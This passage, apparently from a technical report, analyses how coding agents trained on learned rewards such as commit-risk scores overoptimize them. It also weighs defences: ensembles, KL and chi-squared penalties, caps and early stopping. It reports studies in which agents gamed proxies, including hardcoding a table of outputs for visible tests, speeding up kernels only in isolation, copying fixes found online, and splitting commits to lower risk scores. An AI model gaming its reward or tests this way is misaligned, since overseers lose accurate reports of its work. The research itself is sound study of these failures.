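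Reinforcement learning also reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n before producing the same improvement or the same damage, although its improvement peaked higher. A trainer therefore can't find a safe divergence with best-of-n and use it as the limit for a reinforcement learning run.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality, and found half the prediction error of a quadratic curve. Models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as answer length, the counterpart of a commit's line count. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization.

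Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. The exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness, because $\ln M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest proxy). Their theory also implies that the useful KL divergence grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

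Later results cast doubt on Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies do not overoptimize sooner. That finding came from only two policy sizes, whose gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes to write stories, with a language model judging pairs of stories. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the eight-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the four-billion-parameter one at about step 320, and the two smallest at about step 460, near the end of the run. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better.

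In the same study, more accurate judges were not always better rewards. Judges that reasoned before judging agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but they trained worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. One of these judges was a better reward partway through its own training, at 79.2% accuracy, than later, at 82.3%.

The gold model in this study was itself fallible. Its preferences matched readers' votes on 79% of story pairs, and in one setting 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak gold score began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare the two kinds of policy, those trained by the verdict-only judges won just 42 of 80 comparisons.

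The KL divergence at which training becomes dangerous also varies between models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at divergences where models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse.

### SWE-RM: a learned score for coding agents

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test on coding agents. Its scorers take the full log of an agent's attempt to fix an issue, together with the final patch, and output the probability that the patch resolves the issue. Scoring doesn't require running any code, but the labels used to train the scorers came from tests.

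Shum and colleagues first compared two early scorers by having each choose the best of several attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified. The two did about equally well, raising the share of solved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when they were used as rewards, training with the first improved the agent steadily, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed. The first scorer's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was a third as large.

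Best-of-n depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt. A scorer with an AUC of 0.75 ranks the failure above the success in a quarter of success-failure pairs, and each of those pairs pushes the policy toward the failure. Shum and colleagues favor this explanation, but the two scorers also had different training data. The better one learned from several models' attempts at tasks from several sources, with two successes for every failure. The other learned from a single outside model's attempts at tasks from one source, with four failures for every success. The experiment cannot separate the effect of AUC or calibration from that of narrow data.

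Shum and colleagues calculated their published AUCs over 16,000 attempts at 500 different tasks. A scorer can do well on that data partly by recognizing easy tasks, which doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same task. The problem is worse for commit-risk predictors, because almost every commit in their test data is for a different task. An AUC of 0.8 on past commits is therefore weak evidence of how well a predictor would rank sixteen patches for one bug.

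The same work shows a downturn in coding like the one Gao and colleagues found. With scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts, choosing from more attempts could lower the share of issues solved. Each additional attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to get an unusually high score.

For the main training runs, Shum and colleagues built a better scorer from about 100,000 attempts and combined its score $s$, between 0 and 1, with the test results. The reward was $1 + s$ if an attempt passed the tests, $s$ if it failed them, and $-0.5 + s$ if the agent did not finish, so a failed attempt could never receive more than one that passed. Agents trained with this combined reward scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for those trained with tests alone. Training with the learned score alone improved performance faster at first but leveled off lower, probably because nothing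 corrected the scorer's errors.

The three-point difference is 15 issues out of 500, with one attempt at each, so it would be weak evidence on its own. Results on four other benchmarks differ in the same direction.

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and learned score | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
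| Learned score alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated learned score | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The last row comes from a third scorer, trained on only 5,000 attempts. It was about as good as the others at best-of-n, but an agent trained with it as a reward scored one half to two thirds as high as an agent trained with tests alone. Checking only the scorer's best-of-n gains would not have revealed this problem.

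A commit-risk score could replace $s$ in the combined reward, as $1 - p$. Tests would still come first, and the score would matter most among patches that pass. But SWE-RM predicts test results, so running the tests exposes its errors. A risk score is meant to predict the defects that tests miss, so nothing would reveal its errors during training.

This also limits a safeguard in *ExecuCritic* (2026), which multiplies a learned critic's contribution by its rank correlation with the test results in each group of attempts. The critic's influence shrinks as the correlation weakens and reverses if it turns negative. With a risk score, this rule could end up rewarding risk. If the patches that pass are larger than those that fail, as they would be where many failures are half-finished, a score that rises with size would give the passing patches lower rewards. The correlation between reward and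 test results would then be negative, and the rule would reverse the reward to favor riskier patches. This is an inference from the formula, and no one has tried it.

### Coding agents that raised a proxy without real gains

Several studies from 2026 measured how often coding agents improve a score without improving the software. They used tests, timings or public scores as proxies, which are in some ways harder to game than a statistical prediction and in other ways easier.

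*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or an operating-system kernel, each with a specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests check features one at a time. Hidden tests check combinations of the same features, which the specification also requires. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code.

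In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table of precomputed outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept whatever scored highest on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

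Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written each feature separately and the features did not work together, which may be due to lack of skill as much as to the proxy. Adding tests of feature combinations to the visible set cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

An earlier study by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measured the effect of longer optimization. Agents built on three models from late 2025 had 100 steps to speed up 43 graphics-processor programs called kernels. They could measure each kernel's speed in isolation, but the real objective was to speed up the training of a whole model that used it. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel became faster in isolation with no gain in the real workload. On ten algorithm-design problems, where the agents had a public score based on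 a few test cases but the real score covered all of them, the corresponding figure was 46.8%. The gap between apparent and real success rates on the kernels grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

Not all of this is gaming, because a real speedup in a kernel that accounts for little of the total running time can leave the whole workload no faster. The figures also pool several versions of the agent, including some that reviewed their own work for reward hacking. Still, the widening gap fits the pattern in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where most of the real gains came early.

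Unlike these two studies, *The Verification Horizon* reports runs in which a model's weights were trained. Qwen's developers used tests as the reward. As training went on, a growing share of the agent's successes relied on shortcuts such as finding the original fix online. Late in the run, its performance without shortcuts fell sharply while the test pass rate stayed high. The developers then added a monitor that penalized known shortcuts during training.

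| Result on SWE-bench Verified | Trained on tests alone | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a known shortcut | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Passed the tests with a known shortcut | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| Passed the tests in total | 77.8% | 65.7% |

The model trained on tests alone looks 12 points better by total pass rate. The comparison of honest work somewhat favors the monitored model, because the same monitor penalized shortcuts in training and identified them in the evaluation, so any shortcut it missed would count as honest work.

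More optimization does not always lead to more gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a line of agents whose software was repeatedly rewritten, with versions kept or discarded based on a numerical grade. Later versions exploited the scoring of kernel tasks less often than earlier ones. However, the grade did not include kernel tasks, so this result is about how habits carry over to new tasks, not about gaming of the grade itself.

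### How commit-risk predictors differ from preference models

The gold-model experiments used preference labels, and a commit-risk predictor differs from a preference model in ways that should move the peak. No experiment has compared the two as rewards, so the right-hand column of the table is inferred from these differences.

| Property | Preference reward model | Commit-risk predictor | Effect on overoptimization |
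|---|---|---|---|
| What is compared | Two answers to the same prompt | Commits that do different jobs | Likelier |
| What the label records | An opinion | A later fix, revert or incident | Less likely, if the label is accurate |
| Who wrote the examples | Often the policy itself | Mostly people | Likelier |
| Base rate | One of each pair is better | About 20% defect-inducing, or 0.2% for outages | Likelier |
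| Delay of the label | As long as a rater takes | Often a year or more | Likelier |
| Unit scored | One answer per prompt | A commit, and the policy decides how many | Likelier, unless the trainer scores the task-level diff |
| Separate check on the result | Often none | Tests | Less likely |

A preference label compares two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty cancels out, but a defect label describes a single commit. The predictor is trained on commits with different purposes, so much of what it learns is which kinds of task are likely to introduce defects. Among attempts at one task, the kind of task is the same, so differences in score depend on other features, such as size, spread and wording, which the policy can change.

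On the other hand, a defect is an event that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas a rater may prefer an answer because it sounds confident. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people really want. The corresponding gap between labels and actual defects should be smaller if the labels come from careful incident reviews. It may not be with SZZ labels, because so many of them are wrong.

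Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the policy's own answers, so the proxies were at least accurate where optimization began. A commit-risk predictor is trained mostly on commits written by people, so an agent's commits differ from its training data from the start. How much this initial mismatch matters is unclear. In one of Shum and colleagues' comparisons, a scorer trained only on another model's attempts had an AUC of 0.778, only slightly below the 0.785 of a scorer trained on the agent's own attempts. Training on a mixture of both raised the AUC to 0.804. But those attempts all came from language models working on similar tasks, so they were more alike than a person's commits and an agent's.

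A predictor has less to learn from when defects are rare. A preference label carries one bit of information when each answer in the pair is equally likely to be better. A defect label that is positive in 20% of cases carries at most 0.72 bits, and one that is positive in 0.2% of cases carries at most about 0.02. At the lower rate, 100,000 labeled diffs would include about 200 outages. The best achievable gain grows slowly with the amount of data, so a predictor of outages might be useful only for very light optimization.

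The delay matters because it rules out the usual way of postponing the peak, which is to collect new labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve if the coefficients stay the same in each round and the distances add up. After $k$ rounds that each cover a distance of $d/k$, the gain is

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k).$$

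Maximizing this over $d$ gives a peak $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high. The rule must fail for large $k$, and the paper does not test it. A commit's defects take months to appear. A chatbot's developers can go through several rounds of retraining in that time, but a commit-risk reward would in practice have $k = 1$. Retraining on defects that reviewers find within days would be faster, but it would teach the predictor about the defects that reviewers notice.

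The easiest difference to remove between chatbots and coding agents is the agent's control over how its work is divided for scoring. A chatbot can lengthen its answer but can't split it into several separately scored answers. Scoring the combined diff for each task puts the same limit on a coding agent, because splitting the work into smaller changes no longer affects what is scored.

The largest advantage code has over conversation is that it can be tested. In the experiments with gold models, the proxy was the only reward, and nothing stopped the policy from giving up real quality for a higher score. A coding agent that must pass the tests first can give up quality only in ways the tests don't catch, but these include the defects that a risk score is meant to prevent.

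## What ensembles and KL penalties can and cannot prevent

Developers who train chatbots on learned rewards have two standard defenses against overoptimization. An ensemble combines several reward models, so the policy gains less from the errors of any one. A KL penalty lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from its starting point, where the reward model is presumably most accurate. Both have reduced overoptimization in experiments with language models. No one appears to have tried either with a commit-risk score, so the commit examples below are based on arithmetic and inference.

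### How an ensemble combines its scores

Suppose $k$ predictors assign a change $x$ the risks $p_1(x), \dots, p_k(x)$. The simplest combination is their mean, $\bar p(x)$. A more cautious trainer can use the worst case, which for a risk score is the highest value:

$$p_{\text{worst}}(x) = \max_i\, p_i(x).$$

A third option adds a penalty for disagreement to the mean:

$$p_{\text{var}}(x) = \bar p(x) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(p_i(x)-\bar p(x)\bigr)^2.$$

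The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the variance counts. For reward models, higher scores are better, so the worst case is the minimum and the variance is subtracted rather than added.

Worst-case aggregation bases the reward on the highest predicted risk, so a change earns a high reward only if every predictor rates it as safe. This works only if the predictors use the same scale. A predictor trained on balanced classes gives inflated risks, so its score would be the highest almost every time and the other predictors would hardly affect the reward.

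### What ensembles achieved in experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles against overoptimization in language-model training. It followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the truth and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five reward models, which in most experiments had 44 million parameters each. All five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the data order and the output layer's initial values. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

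With best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, or about 75% with the flipped labels. The worst-case and variance-penalized versions showed no overoptimization. The plain mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy, because one member that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious ensembles reduced it but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Ensembles of four and five members worked about equally well, and both clearly beat ensembles of three.

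Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference labels. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared the same run.

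The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed once a policy optimized against them. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time. On a Reddit summarization task, a larger reward model compared the summaries chosen by best-of-n with those of the starting policy.

| Scorer (three billion parameters per model) | Share of comparisons won |
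|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run, averaged | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs, averaged | 90.0% |

Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores worked less well than the other ways of combining them, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Making the ensemble members more diverse therefore helped more than combining their scores more pessimistically.

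Even the diverse ensembles did not stop some kinds of reward hacking. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to all the ensemble members making the same mistakes on answers far from their training data.

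### Errors that every member shares

A simple model shows the limit of averaging. Suppose each predictor's error is the sum of a shared part with variance $\sigma_c^2$ and a part of its own with variance $\sigma_u^2$, all independent. The error of the mean then has variance

$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{k}.$$

Adding predictors to an ensemble reduces the error variance that is independent between them but not the variance they share. If 80% of each predictor's error variance is shared, an ensemble of five still has 84% of the error variance of a single predictor, and an infinite ensemble would have 80%.

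The predictors in an ensemble will probably all rate small commits as safer, because that pattern comes from the data. Suppose five predictors score the 400-line change from the splitting example, and the trainer averages risk over commits. The numbers are illustrative.

| Predictor | One 400-line commit | Each of eight 50-line commits | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
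| B | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| E | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Worst case | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The variance is 0.0008 in both columns, so penalizing it does not change the gain either. An ensemble of LApredict models would be pointless because they all rank commits by lines added.

An ensemble helps when only one predictor is wrong. Suppose predictor A has learned from a few chance cases that the word "housekeeping" in a commit message means low risk. Without the word, all five predictors give a commit a risk of 0.40. Adding it lowers A's score to 0.10, which lowers the mean by 0.06 but leaves the worst case, the highest of the five scores, at 0.40. The variance is only 0.0144, so a penalty on it would need a $\lambda$ of about 4.2 to cancel the gain. The best value for best-of-n in Coste and colleagues' experiments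 was 0.5, but their scores were not confined to the range from 0 to 1. A trainer who combines log-odds instead of probabilities would need a $\lambda$ of about 0.7 in this example.

An ensemble needs at least one member that doesn't respond to change size to be useful against splitting. Suppose a sixth predictor gives the 400-line change a risk of 0.30 whether or not the agent splits it. The gain from splitting falls from 0.24 to 0.20 under the mean and to 0.14 under the worst case. Predictors with different inputs are therefore more useful than copies with different seeds. Where possible, they should also learn from different labels, such as reverts or incident reports, so that they don't all share SZZ's bias against changes to old code.

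Most newer ensembles are designed to use less compute or to have more diverse members. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists some whose members share most of one network, others that average the members' weights into a single model, and others that send each input to a few specialized subnetworks. None of these designs removes an error that comes from the data.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to give low scores to the answers a policy selects using it, while still fitting the preference data. For commits, this could lower the scores of strange changes that no programmer has submitted. It would probably do little to stop agents from splitting changes into small commits, because the predictor still has to fit the thousands of small, clean commits in its training data.

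Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared random and systematic reward errors on a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. A four-billion-parameter model had to name the features that determined an access-control decision. One faulty reward checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize unnecessary ones. After training on it, the model scored 0.940 on the faulty reward, but its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 because it named too many features. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. Random errors in reading the model's answers only weakened learning. The faulty reward caused harm in all ten replication runs, though the size of the harm varied. Averaging could remove the random errors, but an ensemble of five copies of the faulty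 check would still reward unnecessary features.

### The policy that a KL penalty produces

With a KL penalty, the trainer maximizes the expected reward minus a cost for leaving the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The best policy has an exact formula,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

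Solving this formula for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\bigl(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\bigr) + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting that into the objective gives $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight.

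In the splitting example, suppose the starting policy splits a change 1% of the time and splitting raises the reward by 0.24. If nothing else about the attempt matters, the formula multiplies the odds of splitting by $e^{0.24/\beta}$. The table compares splitting with writing a more careful fix that really is safer. The starting policy does this 0.1% of the time, and doing so raises the reward by 0.10. The two choices are independent, and their rewards add up.

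| $\beta$ | Changes the policy splits | KL divergence from splitting, in nats | Attempts with the careful fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 1.9 | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 4.6 | 13% |

Always splitting adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, of KL divergence per task, however many lines the agent writes. This is small because the starting policy already splits occasionally. The penalty depends on how unusual a behavior was at the start, not on whether it is honest. Keeping splitting below 2% would require a $\beta$ of about 0.34, at which the careful fix would hardly become more common.

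A KL penalty does even less to prevent habits that are already common in the starting policy. In the parser example, where the tests covered only one caller, the narrow guard received 0.15 more reward than the full fix. If the starting policy writes each of them half the time, the trained policy writes the guard 82% of the time at $\beta$ = 0.1 and 95% at 0.05. A policy that always writes the guard has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting policy.

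Theory about how far to optimize does not rule out such habits either. Under Aouad and colleagues' logarithmic rule, 100,000 relevant comparisons would justify a KL budget of about 11.5 nats, and if only 1% of them were relevant, the budget would still be 6.9 nats. Either budget allows always splitting, which takes 4.6 nats. Their model covers the limits of learning from a finite number of comparisons, whereas the error here is a systematic preference for small commits.

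Some experimental results are consistent with this. Gao and colleagues note that very small, well-targeted changes to a policy could substantially alter its behavior within a small KL budget. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that models held to a smaller KL budget relied more on answer length. A tight budget may therefore favor simple features, because changing them uses the least KL.

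### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty improves the trade-off between true quality and distance from the starting policy, and found no measurable improvement. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty coefficient. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping an unpenalized run at that point. Policies trained with the penalty reached higher proxy scores at the same distance, but their gold scores were no higher. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of all their other experiments, though they cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

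*Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that the penalized policies, which had higher proxy scores at the same KL distance, must have learned different behavior from the unpenalized ones, even if the average quality was the same. For a coding agent, two policies with the same average quality could differ in how often they split changes or write narrow fixes.

### Heavy-tailed errors and a bounded score

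A KL penalty can fail much more severely when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, while its true quality is no better than at the start.

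Suppose the starting policy's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion attempts. If training raises this to once in a thousand, the average reward rises by at least 1, but the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.013 nats. With a threshold of one million, the same gain requires less than 0.0001 nats. If the extreme rewards come from the scorer's errors, the agent can obtain them with almost no change to its ordinary work.

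This result does not apply to a risk score between 0 and 1. A policy that finds the lowest-scoring change once in a thousand attempts can improve its average by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues state that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophic form. They also found that rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by about 0.02.

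A trainer can lose this protection by switching to an unbounded reward, such as log-odds or a sum of $1-p$ over an unlimited number of commits. These rewards aren't necessarily heavy-tailed, but they could be. Scoring the task-level diff as a single probability keeps the reward bounded.

Boundedness also doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization. The gain of 0.24 from splitting lies well within the bounds. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimization succeeds when errors are light-tailed, but only if the errors are independent of true quality and quality has no upper limit. They suspect that the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' work fell because the errors were not independent of quality.

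One of their examples shows how dependence can do this even when the scorer is unbiased at every level of quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed and the scorer is exact, except for solutions within one standard deviation of average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores come almost entirely from solutions of roughly average quality that the scorer overrates. As the trainer selects for ever higher scores, the average quality of the selected solutions returns to where it started.

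The bound also keeps the score from reflecting how serious a defect is. A defect that misplaces a button counts the same as one that stops all payments. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge gains and losses if the trainer clipped its rewards. A defect probability likewise gives a coding agent no reason to take more care where a failure would do more harm.

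### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy does something the starting policy rarely did. For a policy $\pi$ and starting policy $\pi_0$, it is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] - 1.$$

Always splitting uses 4.6 nats of KL divergence but has a chi-squared divergence of 99. They prove that the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

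$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy and $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation. The proof suggests subtracting $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward, so a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

With illustrative values of $\sigma$ = 0.15 and $\rho$ = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.13, and always splitting incurs a penalty of 1.29, more than five times its gain. Splitting half as often halves both the gain and the penalty, so the penalty would stop splitting completely.

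However, it would also stop most useful changes. By the same arithmetic, a new habit yields a net gain only if the coefficient is below $\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $\Delta$ is the gain in reward and $p$ is how often the starting policy already shows the habit. That limit is 0.024 for splitting, 0.003 for the careful fix and 0.075 for the narrow guard. As with the KL penalty, any coefficient low enough to allow the careful fix also allows the other two.

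In experiments, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the theory might suggest. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a learned reward, the median true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. For each method, they chose the coefficient that gave the best true reward, which someone training on a commit-risk score could not measure in time.

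Their other change, which may matter more for agents that work in many steps, was to penalize differences in the situations a policy reaches instead of in its individual actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, slightly lower doses at each step eventually produced dangerous glucose levels. The best penalties on actions left the policy slightly worse than the starting one, while a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together achieved most of the possible improvement. A coding agent could similarly make many small, ordinary-looking choices that leave a repository in an unusual state. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

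### Constraints and caps

A trainer can also limit how much the policy gains from a low score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for matching its intent. They measured quality by averaging other text metrics. As each reward rose, quality improved up to a value they call the proxy point, then declined. Because the two rewards were correlated, the pair of reward values that gave the best quality differed from the two proxy points found separately.

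They then trained the policy to reach each proxy point without going past it. During training, the algorithm raises the weight of each reward while its score is below the target and lowers it once the score is above. This improved the quality measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a single learned reward model and had to change the weight rule, because the weights stayed high too long after the policy met its target.

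A target for a risk score would be hard to find. Moskovitz and colleagues located their proxy points by measuring true quality repeatedly, but the true number of defects is unknown for months. A target also limits only the average score, not how the policy reaches it. If every task resembled the 400-line example and the target were an average risk of 0.25, the policy could meet it by splitting 62.5% of its changes. One version of the method trains the policy to stay as close to the starting policy as possible while meeting the target, which favors whichever way of meeting it requires the least KL divergence.

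Another option is to treat risk as a cost instead of a reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes this approach, called Safe RLHF, which maximizes a reward minus a KL penalty while keeping the expected cost below a threshold. Tests could supply the reward, and the risk score could serve as the cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the threshold. Both methods limit the average cost, so a policy could offset one very risky change with several trivial ones.

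Capping the reward for each attempt avoids this. The parser example already set this cap at the risk of a reference solution. With a general threshold $\tau$, the trainer subtracts $\max(0,\,p-\tau)$. In the splitting example, the undivided change has a risk of 0.40 and the pieces average 0.16.

| Threshold $\tau$ | Gain from splitting | Changes the policy splits at $\beta$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
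| No cap | 0.24 | 55% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 17% |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 1% |

A threshold of 0.16 or lower would leave the full gain from splitting in place. At 0.40, splitting earns nothing, but neither does a real improvement from 0.40 to 0.20. No single threshold suits every task. The size-only predictor from the splitting example gives a 40-line change a risk of about 0.15, so a threshold of 0.40 would never apply to such changes, however careless they were. The trainer could instead set $\tau$ for each task, using the risk of the reference solution or, if there is none, the median risk of the starting policy's passing attempts.

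### Stopping early

To stop a run before true quality declines, the trainer has to know when the decline will start. The proxy score doesn't show this, but disagreement within an ensemble can reveal some problems. In Coste and colleagues' runs with noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized their mean. But if every predictor favored small commits, a policy that split its changes into smaller commits would not cause such an increase.

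A fall in the predictor's accuracy on the agent's latest work can also be misleading. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied scorers that check one of several requirements for success. On grade-school mathematics problems, a scorer for answer format had an AUC of 0.92 at predicting overall success before training and 0.51 afterward, although the policy's success rate had risen from 30% to 65%. The scorer still detected badly formatted answers almost perfectly, but the policy now rarely produced them, so nearly all its remaining failures had other causes. A trainer who stopped the run because the AUC fell would have mistaken the policy's improvement for a fault in the scorer.

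Even a well-timed stop may come too late to prevent habits that are easy to learn, such as splitting. If a run passes through roughly the same policies as a gradual reduction in $\beta$, splitting would reach half of all attempts at $\beta$ = 0.052, long before the useful behavior, the careful fix, does at $\beta$ = 0.014.

Using other rewards alongside the risk score makes it even harder to choose when to stop training because, as Moskovitz and colleagues point out, different rewards stop being useful at different times. An agent might still be learning to pass more tests when the risk score has already become harmful. The trainer could then set the risk score's weight to zero and continue training on tests.

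### Which remedy works against which behavior

The entries in this table are inferences from the formulas and examples above. When an agent splits its changes within a task, scoring the task-level diff is still more reliable than any of these remedies.

| Remedy | Splitting | Doing less | Imitating safe commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one predictor with different seeds | No help if all favor small commits | No help, since all rate smaller changes as safer | Helps against wording that misleads only some members |
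| Predictors with different inputs and labels | Partial help if one ignores size | Little help, since a narrow fix may really introduce fewer defects | More help, but not against patterns common to all the data |
| KL penalty | Slows it, but also slows rarer useful behavior | Weak where narrow fixes are already common | Weak against phrases the starting policy already uses |
| Chi-squared penalty | Can stop it, along with rare useful behavior | Needs a higher coefficient than splitting does | Stronger than KL against rare phrases |
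| Cap on the reward for low risk | Removes the gain if the undivided change is already below the threshold | Removes the gain if the full fix is already below it | Removes any gain below the threshold |
| Early stopping | Weak, because the habit can spread early | Weak where narrow fixes are already common | Helps against tricks that take long to find |

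## How to test the score before training and watch it afterwards

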